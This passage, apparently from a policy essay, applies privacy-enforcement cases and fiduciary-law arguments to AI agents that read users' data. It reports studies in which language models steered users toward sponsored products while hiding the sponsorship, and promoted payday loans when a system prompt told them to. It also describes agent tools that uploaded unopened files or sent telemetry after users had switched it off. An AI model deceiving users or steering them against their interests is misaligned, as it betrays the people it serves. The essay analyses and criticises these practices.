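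Some caution about the attorneys general is reasonable. Both stress the Chinese ties of some makers, and Paxton was running for the Senate partly on his suits against technology companies, according to *Big Tech finds a foe in Texas’ robust consumer protection laws* (Cobler, 2026). A candidate's press releases aren't the best source on how software works, though the allegations may still be correct.

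TechRadar's *Smart TVs study suggests opting out of data tracking doesn't always work* describes independent research by a US team that found automatic content recognition (ACR) continuing on some TV platforms after users had opted out. That would be a failure of consent even if the original consent screen had been perfect, because the FTC's definition of consent includes a way to withdraw it. The same article reports that a Portuguese consumer group, Citizens Voice, has asked the courts to examine LG's data collection. LG denies that its sets are "spy TVs".

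### Smart Driver and the insurers

The TV cases are mostly about viewing histories and advertising. GM's customers could lose money.

GM's connected service, OnStar, can call for help after a crash and provide navigation. The FTC's *Complaint* describes how GM enrolled people at the dealership using three screens. The first asked them to accept the terms. Anyone who tried to decline got a warning that declining would deactivate "all services", including automatic crash response.

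The second screen had a single "I Accept" button for both alerts about the car, such as low tire pressure, and OnStar Smart Driver, an unrelated feature that recorded how the customer drove. A customer who wanted the alerts had to accept Smart Driver too. The last screen summarized the customer's choices and listed "Notifications", but left out Smart Driver. GM had also told dealers to describe Smart Driver as a notification that helped with the car's maintenance.

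Smart Driver looked like a game to drivers, with badges and "streaks". GM told them it collected data to show them their own driving activity, but it also sold records of hard braking, hard acceleration, seat belt use and speeds above 80 miles per hour. The buyers included Verisk and LexisNexis, consumer reporting agencies that compile files on people for businesses such as insurers. Their reports typically covered six months of driving, and LexisNexis listed every event with its date and time. Many drivers found out only after an insurer had raised their premium or refused them a policy.

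GM sold location data too. From at least 2018, it recorded cars' positions every three seconds, eventually for about nine million vehicles. It licensed this data to one company and later to another. With GM's approval, the second company passed the data on for uses such as analyzing outdoor advertising and choosing sites for shops. The readings for one car were precise enough to follow it around a hospital parking garage.

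GM ended its contracts with Verisk and LexisNexis in March 2024 and dropped Smart Driver that June. The FTC charged GM with deception for telling drivers that the data was for their own use while selling it to companies that supplied insurers. It also charged GM with unfairness, which was easier to support than the unfairness charge against Vizio because a higher premium is an injury measurable in dollars.

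The FTC announced the case in January 2025, under chair Lina Khan. A year later, under Andrew Ferguson, it voted 2-0 to finalize the settlement with no changes to the terms. GM neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

For the next 20 years, GM needs affirmative express consent before it collects, uses or shares the location and driving data that the order covers. It must ask separately for each unrelated feature, so it can't use one button again to get consent for both tire alerts and driver tracking. Drivers can request a copy of their data or ask GM to delete it, and can turn off location tracking if their car's technology allows it. For the first five years, GM may not give the data to consumer reporting agencies at all.

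GM can still use the data without consent for purposes such as sending a car's location to emergency responders, handling recalls, investigating cyberattacks and answering lawful government requests. It can also use the data to improve or develop products, as long as this doesn't include marketing and GM removes identifying details from any data it gives to outside companies.

Companies other than carmakers can also collect this information. Texas had already sued the insurer Allstate over an app that tracked drivers, according to ConsumerAffairs' *General Motors, OnStar sold consumer data without consent*.

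### The tests applied to an agent

The user in the earlier example asked ChatGPT to read the medical bills in her Gmail and compare three health plans. The requirements in the TV and car cases would apply to her session roughly as follows.

| Requirement | How Vizio or GM fell short, according to the FTC | What it would mean for her session |
|---|---|---|
| Notice apart from the general terms | GM relied on a privacy statement that didn't make its data sales clear | A line about training in OpenAI's privacy policy wouldn't be enough |
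| An affirmative act | Vizio switched ACR on itself | Leaving a training setting on wouldn't count as agreeing to it |
| Consent before collection | Vizio installed ACR on older TVs and then showed a vague message | OpenAI would have to ask before the agent opened her first bill |
| A stated use | GM offered drivers a record of their own driving and sold it to companies that supplied insurers | Permission to compare plans wouldn't cover selling her medical history to an insurer |

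Her consent is strongest for the task itself, since she chose to connect Gmail and asked the agent to read the bills. If OpenAI sold what it learned to one of the three insurers, the case would be much like GM's, because data she shared for her own benefit would raise the price she pays. There is no evidence that OpenAI does this.

Training is a harder case. She asked for a comparison, and improving OpenAI's models is a separate use. Vizio's order would require consent for any collection of viewing data, with no exception for product improvement. GM's order has such an exception, and if the FTC included it in an order against an AI developer, the developer might be able to train on her bills without asking her. Carmakers have good reason to study hard braking when they design brakes, but it is less clear that the same reasoning justifies training a model on someone's medical correspondence.

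The rule against bundling would probably affect Google more. Gemini's "Keep activity" setting, which controls both Gmail access and training, resembles GM's single button for tire alerts and Smart Driver. The order against GM also forbids making a service worse because someone refuses consent, unless the service technically requires the data. Searching a mailbox doesn't seem to require training a model on the results, so a similar order would probably force Google to split the setting.

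Grok Build does worst on these tests. Its repository uploads began without any separate act of agreement, so it would not have passed even if xAI had disclosed them somewhere in its documentation. xAI's marketing claim that no code left the machine would also raise a question of deception.

None of this binds AI developers directly. In its replies to public comments on the GM settlement, the FTC (2026) assured car dealers that only the companies named in the order could be liable for violating it. The Vizio, GM, Samsung and LG cases all ended in settlements, so they show what enforcers will demand and companies will accept, which may be more or less than a court would require.

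### People who click without reading

One objection is that people click through consent screens however well a company writes them, and the GM case offers some support for this. A New York Times reporter wrote that neither she nor her husband remembered seeing the screen that enrolled them in Smart Driver. The FTC acknowledged that buyers who wanted to limit sharing might "throw up their hands" rather than risk losing features of a new car. Vizio's second pop-up finally mentioned viewing data in 2016, but it disappeared after 30 seconds and reached only people watching at the time.

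Clearer consent screens would help some people. One customer told GM, "Had I been aware of it, I definitely would not have selected it." But someone who wants to drive a new car home, or finish an insurance comparison before the enrollment deadline, has a reason to press "Accept" without reading carefully.

Agents make consent harder. When the user connects her mailbox, neither she nor OpenAI knows which emails the agent will open, so her consent can't be very specific. The agent could ask before each of its thirty-one tool calls, but she would probably start approving them automatically. Her brother, whose biopsy appears in one of the emails, wouldn't be asked for consent.

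For these reasons, the parts of GM's order that don't depend on consent may matter more. The clearest example is the five-year ban on sharing data with consumer reporting agencies, which applies even if a driver agrees. Two trade associations, representing consumer data companies and insurers, asked the FTC to remove the ban. They argued that it would harm consumers and limit competition in insurance priced by how people drive. The FTC replied that drivers who wanted discounts based on their driving could still send data directly to their insurers through phone apps or devices in the car.

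GM must also collect no more data than it reasonably needs for each purpose, and publish how long it keeps each type. It had 180 days to delete data it already held, unless the driver consented to GM keeping it or an exception applied. A similar rule for agents would limit how long a developer could keep the user's bills, even if she had clicked "Accept" on everything.

Drivers who decline OnStar must be able to stop GM from remotely collecting any data from their cars, with narrow exceptions for purposes such as safety and software updates. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) describes this provision as unique to the GM order. A similar rule would be hard to apply to an agent that runs on a remote model, because the agent can't work without sending data.

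The order does less about data that GM has already sold. GM has to ask the buyers to delete it, and can't share more data with them until they confirm that they received the request. The buyers don't have to prove that they deleted anything.

Outsiders also have limited means of checking GM's compliance. Vizio must have an independent professional assess its privacy program every two years for 20 years, though nothing requires it to publish the results. GM's order requires no such assessment. GM must give the FTC a sworn report after one year and further reports if asked, and keep records of the notice each driver saw and when the driver agreed. The FTC can inspect these records and interview willing staff. Steve Banton, a member of the public, asked the FTC to narrow the safety exceptions, make GM log every use of data under them and require outside audits with public results. The FTC said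 it had been "mindful of the critical importance" of safe driving when it considered the exceptions, and left the order unchanged.

GM's drivers got no refunds because the Supreme Court's decision in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* prevented the FTC from obtaining money for them in this case. If GM violates the order, it could face a civil penalty, which the FTC put at up to $51,744 per violation in 2025. That gives GM a good reason to comply, but some of the order's limits depend on what data GM can show it needs. The disputes over telemetry in Windows and Android also involve the question of what data a company needs.

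## Necessity in the operating system disputes

Under EU law, a company may collect only the personal data it needs, even if the user has agreed to hand over more. The data minimization rule in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the company's purposes. The company has to state its purpose before anyone can judge what it needs. A companion rule, purpose limitation, bars it from collecting data for one purpose and using it for another without a new legal basis.

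To compare health plans, an agent needs the user's medical bills but not her brother's email about his biopsy. But if the stated purpose were "improving our services", a developer could argue that it needed almost anything in her mailbox.

Microsoft and Google both argued that they needed data from people's computers and phones to keep their products working, and Google also mentioned security. Their argument is the closest earlier parallel to the case for safety monitoring of AI agents. In both cases, a company collects data from everybody to find a small number of faults or attacks, and outsiders can't easily tell how useful each piece of data is. The data also has commercial uses, so security may not be the only reason for collecting it. One difference is that engineers can often diagnose a crash without reading the document that was open, while a developer looking for misuse may have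 to read what the user asked the agent to do.

### Basic and full telemetry in Windows 10

When Microsoft released Windows 10 in July 2015, people with the home edition could reduce its telemetry but not turn it off. The "basic" level covered the device, its crashes and the apps on it. The "full" level, which was the default, added more detail about how people used their apps and which sites they visited in Microsoft's Edge browser.

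France's data protection regulator, the CNIL, carried out seven online inspections of Windows 10 in April and June 2016, according to Hunton's *CNIL Serves Formal Notice to Microsoft*. On June 30 it issued a formal notice, which orders a company to comply by a deadline but does not itself impose a fine. CMS's *Windows 10* (2017) counts six breaches of French law in the notice, including excessive data collection even at the basic level. Microsoft was recording which apps people installed and how long they spent in each, to identify problems and improve its products. The CNIL said these data were "not necessary for the operation of the service", as quoted in Fortune (2016).

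The two sides measured need against different purposes. Usage times could well help Microsoft improve Windows, for instance by showing that people give up on an app that keeps freezing. But a computer runs fine without Microsoft knowing that its owner spent three hours playing chess. The CNIL chose the narrower purpose of running the service, and by that standard the data was excessive.

Microsoft asked for three more months to comply, until January 2017. According to the CNIL statement in Global Security Mag's *Windows 10*, it then cut the volume of data collected at the basic level by nearly half, keeping only what was strictly necessary for the system to work properly. The CNIL accepted this and closed the case. Volume is a crude measure of privacy, because a single line naming a fertility app can reveal more than a long report about a graphics card. Still, Microsoft kept maintaining Windows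 with about half the data, so the other half can't have been indispensable.

The Dutch regulator published its own findings in October 2017, when Windows 10 was running on four million active devices in the Netherlands. The Jakarta Post's *Dutch slam Windows 10 for breaking privacy laws* (2017) reported its finding that Microsoft continuously collected data about people's apps and web browsing without clearly informing them. Even at the basic level of data collection, some of the data was sensitive, according to gHacks' *Microsoft butts heads with Dutch DPA over Windows 10 Privacy*. The regulator also objected to Microsoft using data to show personalized ads.

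The Dutch case was more about what users could know than about what Microsoft needed. The regulator concluded that people couldn't give valid consent through the Windows settings because Microsoft didn't clearly explain how it used the data. Redmond Channel Partner's *Windows 10 vs Dutch Privacy Laws* (2017) reports that the regulator's own researchers relied on an internal Microsoft tool for some of their results, because Microsoft gave users no access to the telemetry. The regulator also found that a Windows update did not always preserve the privacy settings a user had chosen (*The Netherlands Finds Microsoft in Violation of Privacy Law*).

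Microsoft disputed the accuracy of some of the findings. It also said that Windows collected data to be "responsive to your needs and interests", according to HotHardware's *Microsoft Windows 10 Violates Privacy Laws*. That purpose is far broader than security and would justify collecting nearly any data.

In 2018 Microsoft released a viewer that shows people the diagnostic data their computers send. The Dutch regulator later confirmed that Microsoft had made the changes it promised. But while checking, the regulator found other data collection that might be unlawful, and in 2019 it referred the matter to the Irish regulator, which supervises Microsoft in the EU.

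### Office and Microsoft 365

The Dutch government was also a large customer of Microsoft Office. In November 2018 the consultancy Privacy Company published an impact assessment of Office for the justice ministry, *DPIA Diagnostic Data in Microsoft Office ProPlus*. It found that Office could send Microsoft between 23,000 and 25,000 types of event, compared with roughly a thousand for Windows 10, and that 20 to 30 engineering teams worked with the data. Customers couldn't switch the collection off, and couldn't read the data because Microsoft had encoded it.

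Some of these diagnostics contained pieces of people's documents. If a civil servant looked up a word in the online spelling checker, for example, the data could include the sentences around it. An engineer might need to know that the spelling checker had failed, but would rarely need the text from the document.

In 2019 Microsoft let business customers choose whether Office sent only "required" diagnostics, "optional" ones as well, or neither. The option to send neither shows that Office could run without this telemetry. Online features such as translation still sent the data they needed to work. The difference between diagnostics and the data a feature needs is close to the one between telemetry and model traffic in an agent.

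The European Commission, the EU's executive, also used Microsoft's products. In May 2021 the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, began investigating the Commission's use of Microsoft 365, the subscription service that includes Office. In March 2024 the EDPS decided that the Commission had broken the data protection rules for EU institutions, which closely resemble the GDPR. Crowell & Moring's *Cloud GDPR risks highlighted by European Commission ruling over Microsoft 365 use* (2025) gives a history of the case.

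Personal data left Europe without adequate safeguards, according to the EDPS's *European Commission's use of Microsoft 365 infringes data protection law* (2024). The Commission's contract also didn't specify clearly enough which types of personal data Microsoft would collect and for which purposes, so nobody could test whether the data was necessary.

The supervisor ordered the Commission to halt the unlawful data flows and renegotiate its contracts by December 2024. The Commission and Microsoft both challenged the decision in court (Digital Watch, *EU reviews Microsoft 365 data compliance*), but they also worked on complying with it. In July 2025 the Commission sent the supervisor amended data protection terms, and on July 11 the supervisor ended the enforcement proceedings (EDPS, *Closure of enforcement proceedings in the Commission's use of Microsoft 365*, 2025).

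According to EDPS's *European Commission brings use of Microsoft 365 into compliance* (2025), the supervisor's finding of compliance covers the Commission's use "as examined by the EDPS" and rests partly on measures that the Commission and Microsoft had scheduled but not yet carried out. Other uses of Microsoft 365 could therefore still be unlawful. It took one of Microsoft's more powerful customers 16 months to resolve the case, and someone with a $20 subscription to an agent can't renegotiate the contract.

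### Google's activity switch

*Rodriguez v. Google*, a class action filed in 2020, concerned a Google account setting called Web & App Activity. Many apps made by other companies contain Google code, called Analytics for Firebase, that reports how people use the app. The plaintiffs had turned off the part of the setting that covers activity in these apps, but Google kept collecting the data. It did not tie the data to their accounts, and it used the data to show advertisers whether their ads had worked.

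Google argued that the setting controlled only what it saved in a user's Google Account, and that users had therefore consented to the rest. In September 2025 a jury rejected this defense and awarded the plaintiffs $425,651,947 of the $31 billion they had requested. It found Google liable for invasion of privacy under California's constitution and for intrusion upon seclusion, a common law claim about prying into private matters. Both claims required a reasonable expectation of privacy and highly offensive conduct. The jury cleared Google of a third claim, under a California law on computer access.

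The evidence included a survey Google commissioned in which people expected the switch to stop Google from saving their activity. One Google employee had described the company's wording as "very deceptive".

The plaintiffs then asked the judge, Richard Seeborg, to make Google stop collecting the data, delete what it had, destroy any models built with it and give up $2.36 billion in profits. He refused all of this in his *Order Denying Equitable Relief and Class Decertification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). He wrote that collecting data with the switch off was "not problematic in isolation", because Google broke the law by misdescribing what it did. He considered that problem fixed because Google had since added a statement to its settings page that it can collect and use data not associated with a user's account "regardless of these settings".

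So Google cured the violation by changing the description of the switch, without having to make the switch do any more than before. The new wording is accurate, and it gives users a chance to object or use another product. But it helps only people who read it, and users still can't turn the collection off.

A Google witness testified that this data was "essential to provide the ad services". Under EU law, though not in this case, that claim would have led to a dispute over whether measuring ads justified collecting the data.

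Seeborg entered final judgment on March 2, 2026, awarding $247 million to Android users and $178 million to the other users (MLex, *US judge finalizes $425.6m jury verdict against Google*, 2026). In August he refused Google's request to overturn the verdict and the plaintiffs' request for a new trial. Google had relied on an appeals court ruling in favor of Microsoft over similar analytics, but Seeborg answered that nobody had accused Microsoft of misleading users (Shopifreaks, *Google loses a second bid to overturn the $425 million privacy verdict*, 2026). Google filed a notice of appeal on September 21, so the award may still be overturned (MediaPost, *Google Appeals $425M Privacy Verdict*, 2026).

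### Data from idle phones

*Csupo v. Google* began in 2019 over data that Android phones sent to Google in the background, even when a phone was lying still with every app closed. Some of that data went over cellular networks and used up allowances people had paid for. The plaintiffs argued that Google could have waited until the phones were on Wi-Fi, according to The Record's *California jury orders Google to pay $314 million over data transfers*.

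Their legal theory was about property more than privacy. They treated the data allowance as something the phone's owner had bought, and accused Google of taking it without permission. The contents of the transfers hardly matter under this theory, because a harmless status message uses some of the allowance just as a location record does.

Google argued that the transfers benefited users, that it couldn't practically limit them to Wi-Fi, and that it had disclosed them and given users controls. Levine's *Google $350M California Android Data Settlement* summarizes this defense and reports that the jury voted 9-3 against Google on July 1, 2025. The jury awarded $314,626,932. Google responded that the verdict reflected a misunderstanding of services critical to Android's security and reliability, according to San Jose Inside's *Google Says It Will Appeal $314.6M Class-action Verdict in San Jose*.

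Even if Google needed all of this data, it may not have needed it immediately. An attack detected on a phone might justify an immediate report over a cellular network. But the plaintiffs said Google's uses included advertising and mapping, and logs for those purposes could surely have been sent over Wi-Fi once the owner got home.

Instead of appealing, Google agreed to pay $350 million, more than the jury had awarded, on condition that the court vacate the verdict. It must also disclose the transfers, ask Android users to consent to them during setup and disable a related setting, according to the Santa Clara County Superior Court's *Official Court Notice of Settlement and Approval Hearing* (2025). The settlement therefore lets the transfers continue, and no appeals court considered the security defense.

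The settlement's status is slightly unclear. *Do you qualify for the $350 million Google settlement for California residents?* (Toth, 2026) gives February 24, 2026 as the date of final approval, but also lists the settlement as "preliminarily approved". Levine could not find an approval order as of late July. Class members had until December 5 to choose how to receive their money, so payments are probably coming. Payments are capped at $100 each, but if all of the roughly 14 million class members were paid, each would get about $16 after fees and costs.

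A parallel federal case, *Taylor v. Google*, covers Android users in the rest of the country. The court approved a $135 million settlement on August 21, 2026. *Google Android $135M Settlement* (Levine, 2026) reports that objectors have appealed and that nobody will be paid until the appeals are over. *Inside the Lawsuit*, from Open Class Actions, reports that Google also agreed to deactivate a Google Play Services switch labeled "allow background data usage," which the plaintiffs said had never stopped the transfers.

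### Unneeded data, misleading switches and hidden contents

These cases involve three different failures, though people often treat them all as one complaint about spying. Each failure has a counterpart in the tests of agents.

| Failure | Example | What the company changed | Similar practice in an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company collected data it didn't need | Microsoft recorded the time people spent in each app | Microsoft cut the basic data by nearly half | Grok Build uploaded files it had never opened |
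| A switch didn't do what users expected | Google collected app data with the activity setting off | Google rewrote the description | Copilot contacted telemetry servers with telemetry "off" |
| Customers couldn't tell what the product sent | Microsoft gave Windows users no access to their telemetry | Microsoft released a viewer | Cursor encoded its traffic, so Pye could read little of it |

Fixing one failure can leave the others in place. A viewer would have let Grok Build's users see that their projects were being uploaded, but xAI would still have had no need for the unopened files. Even a switch that worked perfectly would have protected only the users who found it.

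Grok Build's "Improve the model" setting is harder to classify. It didn't stop the upload, but it may only have controlled training. Google made a similar argument about its activity switch and lost, partly because of evidence about what ordinary users thought the switch did. xAI would have a better argument, because "Improve the model" is a narrower label than "Web & App Activity". A survey of what users expect from the training settings in ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok would be useful.

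### Who had to show that the data was needed

The GDPR requires a company to be able to show that it follows the rules, including data minimization. In practice, regulators have to do a lot of work first. The CNIL inspected Windows and identified the excessive data before Microsoft cut it. In the Microsoft 365 case, the Commission, as the customer, had to show compliance. A business in the EU that gives its staff an agent would be in a similar position, because it would have to know what the developer collects from staff sessions and why.

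Neither Android jury had to decide whether Google needed the data. The plaintiffs had to prove their own claims, and Google could defend itself by showing that users had consented. The order against GM does tie some data collection to need.

EU law accepts security as a reason to process personal data without consent if the processing is strictly necessary and proportionate. The EU's Court of Justice applied this in 2023, in a dispute between Meta and Germany's competition authority over data that Facebook collected from other websites and apps. It accepted network security as a legitimate interest but told the German court to check whether Facebook needed this data for that purpose. The Court of Justice also doubted that product improvement could outweigh users' interests in that case. A developer that keeps session traces for both security and training would therefore have to justify each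 purpose separately.

Microsoft's products are some of the best evidence on what security requires. Business editions of Windows 10 had a telemetry level below "basic", called "security", which mostly collected data for malware protection and for the telemetry system itself. Microsoft evidently thought it could keep business computers secure with less data than it required from computers running consumer editions.

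Microsoft could reply that banks have their own security staff, and that it can offer them this level only because millions of other computers report new attacks. If everyone chose the lowest level, Microsoft might learn of those attacks too late. The problem is worse for safety monitoring of agents, because someone planning to misuse an agent would be among the first to opt out. That is a good reason to make some monitoring compulsory. A developer would still have to show which parts of a session it needs for monitoring and how long it must keep them.

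## What loyalty to the user would require

A duty of loyalty depends on whose interests the company served, not only on whether the user agreed (consent) or whether the company needed the data (data minimization). Suppose OpenAI had the user's clear consent to read her medical bills and needed every one of them to compare the health plans. OpenAI would still be disloyal if the agent recommended the plan whose insurer paid OpenAI the most.

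No federal statute places this duty on the developers of AI agents. Proposals to create one borrow from agency law, the body of US law on people who act for others, such as brokers, lawyers and employees.

### What a human agent owes

In agency law, an agent is a person who acts for another person, called the principal. The relationship begins when the principal shows that she wants the agent to act for her, the agent agrees, and the principal keeps the right to control the work. Courts often consult the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the American Law Institute's 2006 summary of the rules. Cheong, Hua and colleagues list the Restatement's duties in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*.

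A human agent must act solely for the principal, and can serve two principals only if both give informed consent. The agent may not take secret commissions or otherwise profit secretly from the position. The agent also owes a duty of confidence, and may not disclose the principal's information or use it for another purpose without permission. Finally, the agent must tell the principal important facts, take reasonable care and follow lawful instructions.

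*A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (Richards and Hartzog, 2022) distinguishes two situations covered by the ban on conflicts. In a conflict of interest, the agent's own gain competes with the principal's, as when a broker secretly owns a share of the house she recommends. In a conflict of duty, the agent also owes a duty to someone else, as when a broker represents both the buyer and the seller.

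A human agent can breach the duty of loyalty without causing any loss. Genasci Smith and colleagues give the example of a lawyer who trades stocks on a client's information. A court can make a disloyal agent give up the profits. A rule like this would avoid the difficulty of showing injury that Ohlhausen raised about Vizio.

### Why agency law doesn't settle the matter

An AI agent can't owe these duties because it isn't a legal person. It also has no money, so winning a lawsuit against it would be pointless.

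Its developer is a more sensible candidate for the duty, but Genasci Smith and colleagues doubt that courts would impose it without a new law. Legal agency requires the principal to have direct control over the agent's actions. The user can tell ChatGPT to compare three health plans, but she can't tell OpenAI how to train the model or which instructions to put ahead of hers. Cheong and colleagues add that control is often split among the company that trained the model, the company that runs it, the business that built the app and the user. This is a bigger obstacle when a deployer builds on another company's model than in our user's session, where OpenAI fills most of those roles itself.

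A developer could accept the duty by contract. Greenwood (2026), in *Loyal Agent Evals*, surveyed the consumer terms for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April and found that none of them accepted it. The terms mostly make users bear the risk of relying on the product, and paying for a "Plus" or "Pro" plan generally doesn't change this. OpenAI's agreement for business customers goes further, stating that the two sides "are not legal partners or agents".

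Companies that sell software to law firms often do the opposite. They agree to act as the firm's confidential agent and to limit how they use its data, because the firm might otherwise lose attorney-client privilege over its documents. Greenwood concludes that the consumer terms are a market choice. That seems right, but the market may not help our user. A law firm can refuse to buy software without these promises, while she has to accept whatever terms come with the app.

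### Users who delegate and expose themselves

The argument for a statute starts with the user's dependence on the company. Balkin's *Information Fiduciaries in the Digital Age* (2014) used the idea of an "information fiduciary" to explain how the law could protect digital privacy without violating the First Amendment. A fiduciary, such as a trustee, must put another person's interests first. Haupt's *Platforms as Trustees* (2020) quotes Balkin's definition of an information fiduciary as a person or business that, because of a relationship, "has taken on special duties with respect to the information" it obtains.

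Richards and Hartzog would impose a duty of loyalty on a company that invites people's trust and controls their data and what they see online, if those people make themselves vulnerable by accepting the invitation and do trust the company. In written answers to the Senate, Hartzog (2023) argued that the more exposed people are to language models, the more loyalty lawmakers should demand. By that standard, a company owes a good deal of loyalty to a user who connects her mailbox to its agent.

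Khan and Pozen (2019) are the best-known critics of this idea. Their article, *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, uses Facebook as its main example. In a *Symposium* post summarizing the article, they argue that a doctor exercises professional judgment for one patient and needs to know the patient's symptoms, while Facebook provides access to a network and has no comparable need to track people across the internet.

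This objection is much weaker against agents. ChatGPT works through one person's bills because it can't answer her question without them. Cheong and colleagues doubt that AI agents can fulfill an agent's duties, but they still think agency law fits AI agents better than it fits earlier digital services. Khan and Pozen's point still applies to data that the task doesn't need. The user's request didn't require Grok Build to upload unopened files, just as showing someone her friends' photos doesn't require Facebook to track her.

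### Conflicts that disclosure doesn't cure

Users can't see when an agent is disloyal. If ChatGPT favored one insurer, our user would get a plausible comparison with no record of the options it had played down. Cheong and colleagues describe tests in which Wu and others gave 23 language models shopping tasks. Most models recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents and hid the sponsorship. Some promoted payday loans when instructed to in the system prompt, which a company writes in advance to direct the model. These experiments show that companies could easily do this, but not that they do it to customers.

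Genasci Smith and colleagues argue that telling users about a conflict works only for people who have the time, attention and skill to evaluate the disclosure, and an alternative if they dislike what they learn. The GM case, in which people forgot the enrollment screen, supports their argument.

Richards and Hartzog therefore want a duty that users can't waive. They consider two versions of loyalty. Under the obedience version, the company does what the user tells it, as a lawyer generally does for a client. Under the best-interests version, the company protects the user even from her own choices. The trustee of a teenage orphan, for instance, can refuse to spend the trust's money on a sports car. Richards and Hartzog mostly prefer the best-interests version, because few people understand the technology well enough to give good instructions.

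One of Richards and Hartzog's examples shows a danger in this. They suggest that a loyal company might keep deleted emails for a short time in case the user pressed "delete" by mistake. That would be helpful, but OpenAI could defend its 30-day deletion window the same way, and a user who deletes a chat about her medical bills probably means it. They say that secretly keeping the data for the company's own use would be disloyal, so their argument justifies only a short delay that the company discloses and doesn't exploit.

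They also admit that a best-interests rule is paternalistic, since some people may want ads based on surveillance. Khan and Pozen raise a different problem with consent. In an ordinary fiduciary relationship, the protected person understands and approves the main terms, but surveys suggested that over two-thirds of Facebook's users didn't know it collected data to classify their interests. However, a child with a trust fund may not understand its terms either, which is a reason to impose duties on the trustee.

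Genasci Smith and colleagues are less strict than Richards and Hartzog, because they allow developers to use data for other purposes with the user's informed consent. This is in tension with their own argument about disclosure. If users can't judge a conflict when a company discloses it, they can't give very well-informed consent to it.

### Placing the duty on companies

From these premises, Genasci Smith and colleagues conclude that the duty should fall on developers and deployers. They propose four obligations.

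| Obligation | What it would mean for the insurance session |
|---|---|
| Disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent | OpenAI would have to tell her if an insurer paid it for referrals |
| Don't steer users toward your own or your partners' products in ways that materially harm their interests | The agent couldn't push a partner's plan when another would have cost her much less |
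| Use data from the session only to carry out her instructions, unless she gives informed consent to another use | OpenAI would need her consent before training on the session |
| Get the user's consent before certain high-stakes actions | The agent could compare plans freely but might have to ask before enrolling her in one |

The duty of loyalty would apply only within the task the user delegated. Genasci Smith and colleagues take this limit from the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974, which makes companies fiduciaries only for certain functions they perform. They would apply the duty first in regulated fields such as healthcare and finance.

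Khan and Pozen's most prominent objection is that directors already owe duties to shareholders. What is good for users will often be bad for shareholders, so a duty to users would create conflicting obligations. Tuch replies in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* that this misunderstands the law of Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated. Directors there must pursue profit within the law, and they can be personally liable if they deliberately make the company break it. A statutory duty to users would therefore limit what directors could do for shareholders, much as a pollution law does. Tuch points out that financial companies already owe duties to clients, and that courts have not treated this conflict as a problem.

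Tuch's legal argument seems stronger. OpenAI and Anthropic are also public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Serwin, Richards and colleagues (2026) go further in *Corporate Law's Duty of Data Loyalty*, arguing that directors already have a duty to keep a company's use of data lawful and sustainable. But the directors owe that duty to the company, so it would give our user no claim of her own.

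The economic half of the objection is harder to answer. Khan and Pozen argue that a company paid only by advertisers has little reason to put users first. Subscriptions give OpenAI some reason to care about its users, though it could still profit from training on their data. A duty of loyalty would have to work against that incentive, and Tuch argues that such duties are most useful when they do.

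Critics also call the duty vague. It is unclear, for example, whether training a model on the user's bills would be against her best interests if she never noticed any harm. Richards and Hartzog treat using customers' data for the company's own purposes as a typical conflict. They would combine the general duty with specific rules and let regulators presume that certain practices are disloyal unless the company shows otherwise. This would help, but someone would still have to decide which practices to include, and Tuch concedes that supporters need to be more specific. Daniel Solove, another privacy scholar, replied on the TeachPrivacy blog that Khan and Pozen took the idea too literally. He had meant to borrow concepts from fiduciary law and adapt them, which makes the idea easier to defend but no more precise.

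Khan and Pozen worry more broadly that calling large platforms "fiduciaries" would make people complacent about the platforms' market power. A company might accept a mild duty of loyalty to avoid stronger regulation or a breakup. Compliance costs could also hurt small rivals, although Richards and Hartzog would make the duties heavier for more powerful companies.

Khan was a fellow at the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group that promoted the critique in *"Information Fiduciaries" Idea Won't Fix Platform Monopolies*. The group has since published a report by Sally Hubbard on AI agents. Its *Who Do AI Agents Work For?* summarizes the report's recommendations, which include fiduciary duties for agents that do the work of human agents, along with audits, data protections and measures to promote competition. The group's support for both fiduciary duties and competition measures suggests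 that a duty of loyalty needn't replace action against monopolies, at least for agents.

### Whether safety monitoring is disloyal

Read literally, the third obligation in the table covers misuse detection. Checking a session for signs of fraud isn't part of carrying out the user's instructions, so the developer would need the user's informed consent. Someone planning a fraud would refuse. The developer could make consent a condition of using the agent, but consent given on those terms would mean little.

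Genasci Smith and colleagues probably didn't intend this. The other uses they name are mostly commercial. They also want Congress to make developers report to the FTC when an agent acts without authorization, causes financial damage or departs seriously from a user's instructions. A developer that couldn't examine sessions would learn about many of these incidents only from complaints, if at all.

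Lawyers and doctors have strong but limited duties of confidence. The American Bar Association's Model Rule 1.6, which most states have adopted in some form, lets a lawyer reveal a client's information to prevent reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm, or to reveal certain crimes and frauds that would cause serious financial injury if the client used the lawyer's services to commit them. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Few people would call a therapist disloyal for warning that victim.

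Safety monitoring goes further because the developer examines the sessions of everyone who uses its service, almost all of whom have done nothing wrong. A lawyer usually learns about a planned crime while doing the client's work, and doesn't search every client's files for signs of one.

A closer parallel is the privacy rule under HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, which Richards and Hartzog praise as a working example of loyalty. The rule lets hospitals use patients' records for treatment, payment and "health care operations" without special permission. Those operations include detecting fraud and abuse, so a hospital can check its billing records for fraud without asking each patient. It would generally need a patient's written authorization to sell the same records to a drug company.

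The two kinds of conflict in agency law help explain why these uses differ. A hospital that sells records has a conflict of interest, because it profits at the patient's expense. A developer that checks for misuse mainly has a conflict of duty, because it has duties to both the user and the people she might harm. Agency law normally requires informed consent for either kind, so the distinction alone doesn't excuse monitoring. But a human agent only has to follow lawful instructions, and no user can reasonably expect help with a fraud. Monitoring takes away some of an honest user's privacy, but it also protects her if a stranger takes over her account.

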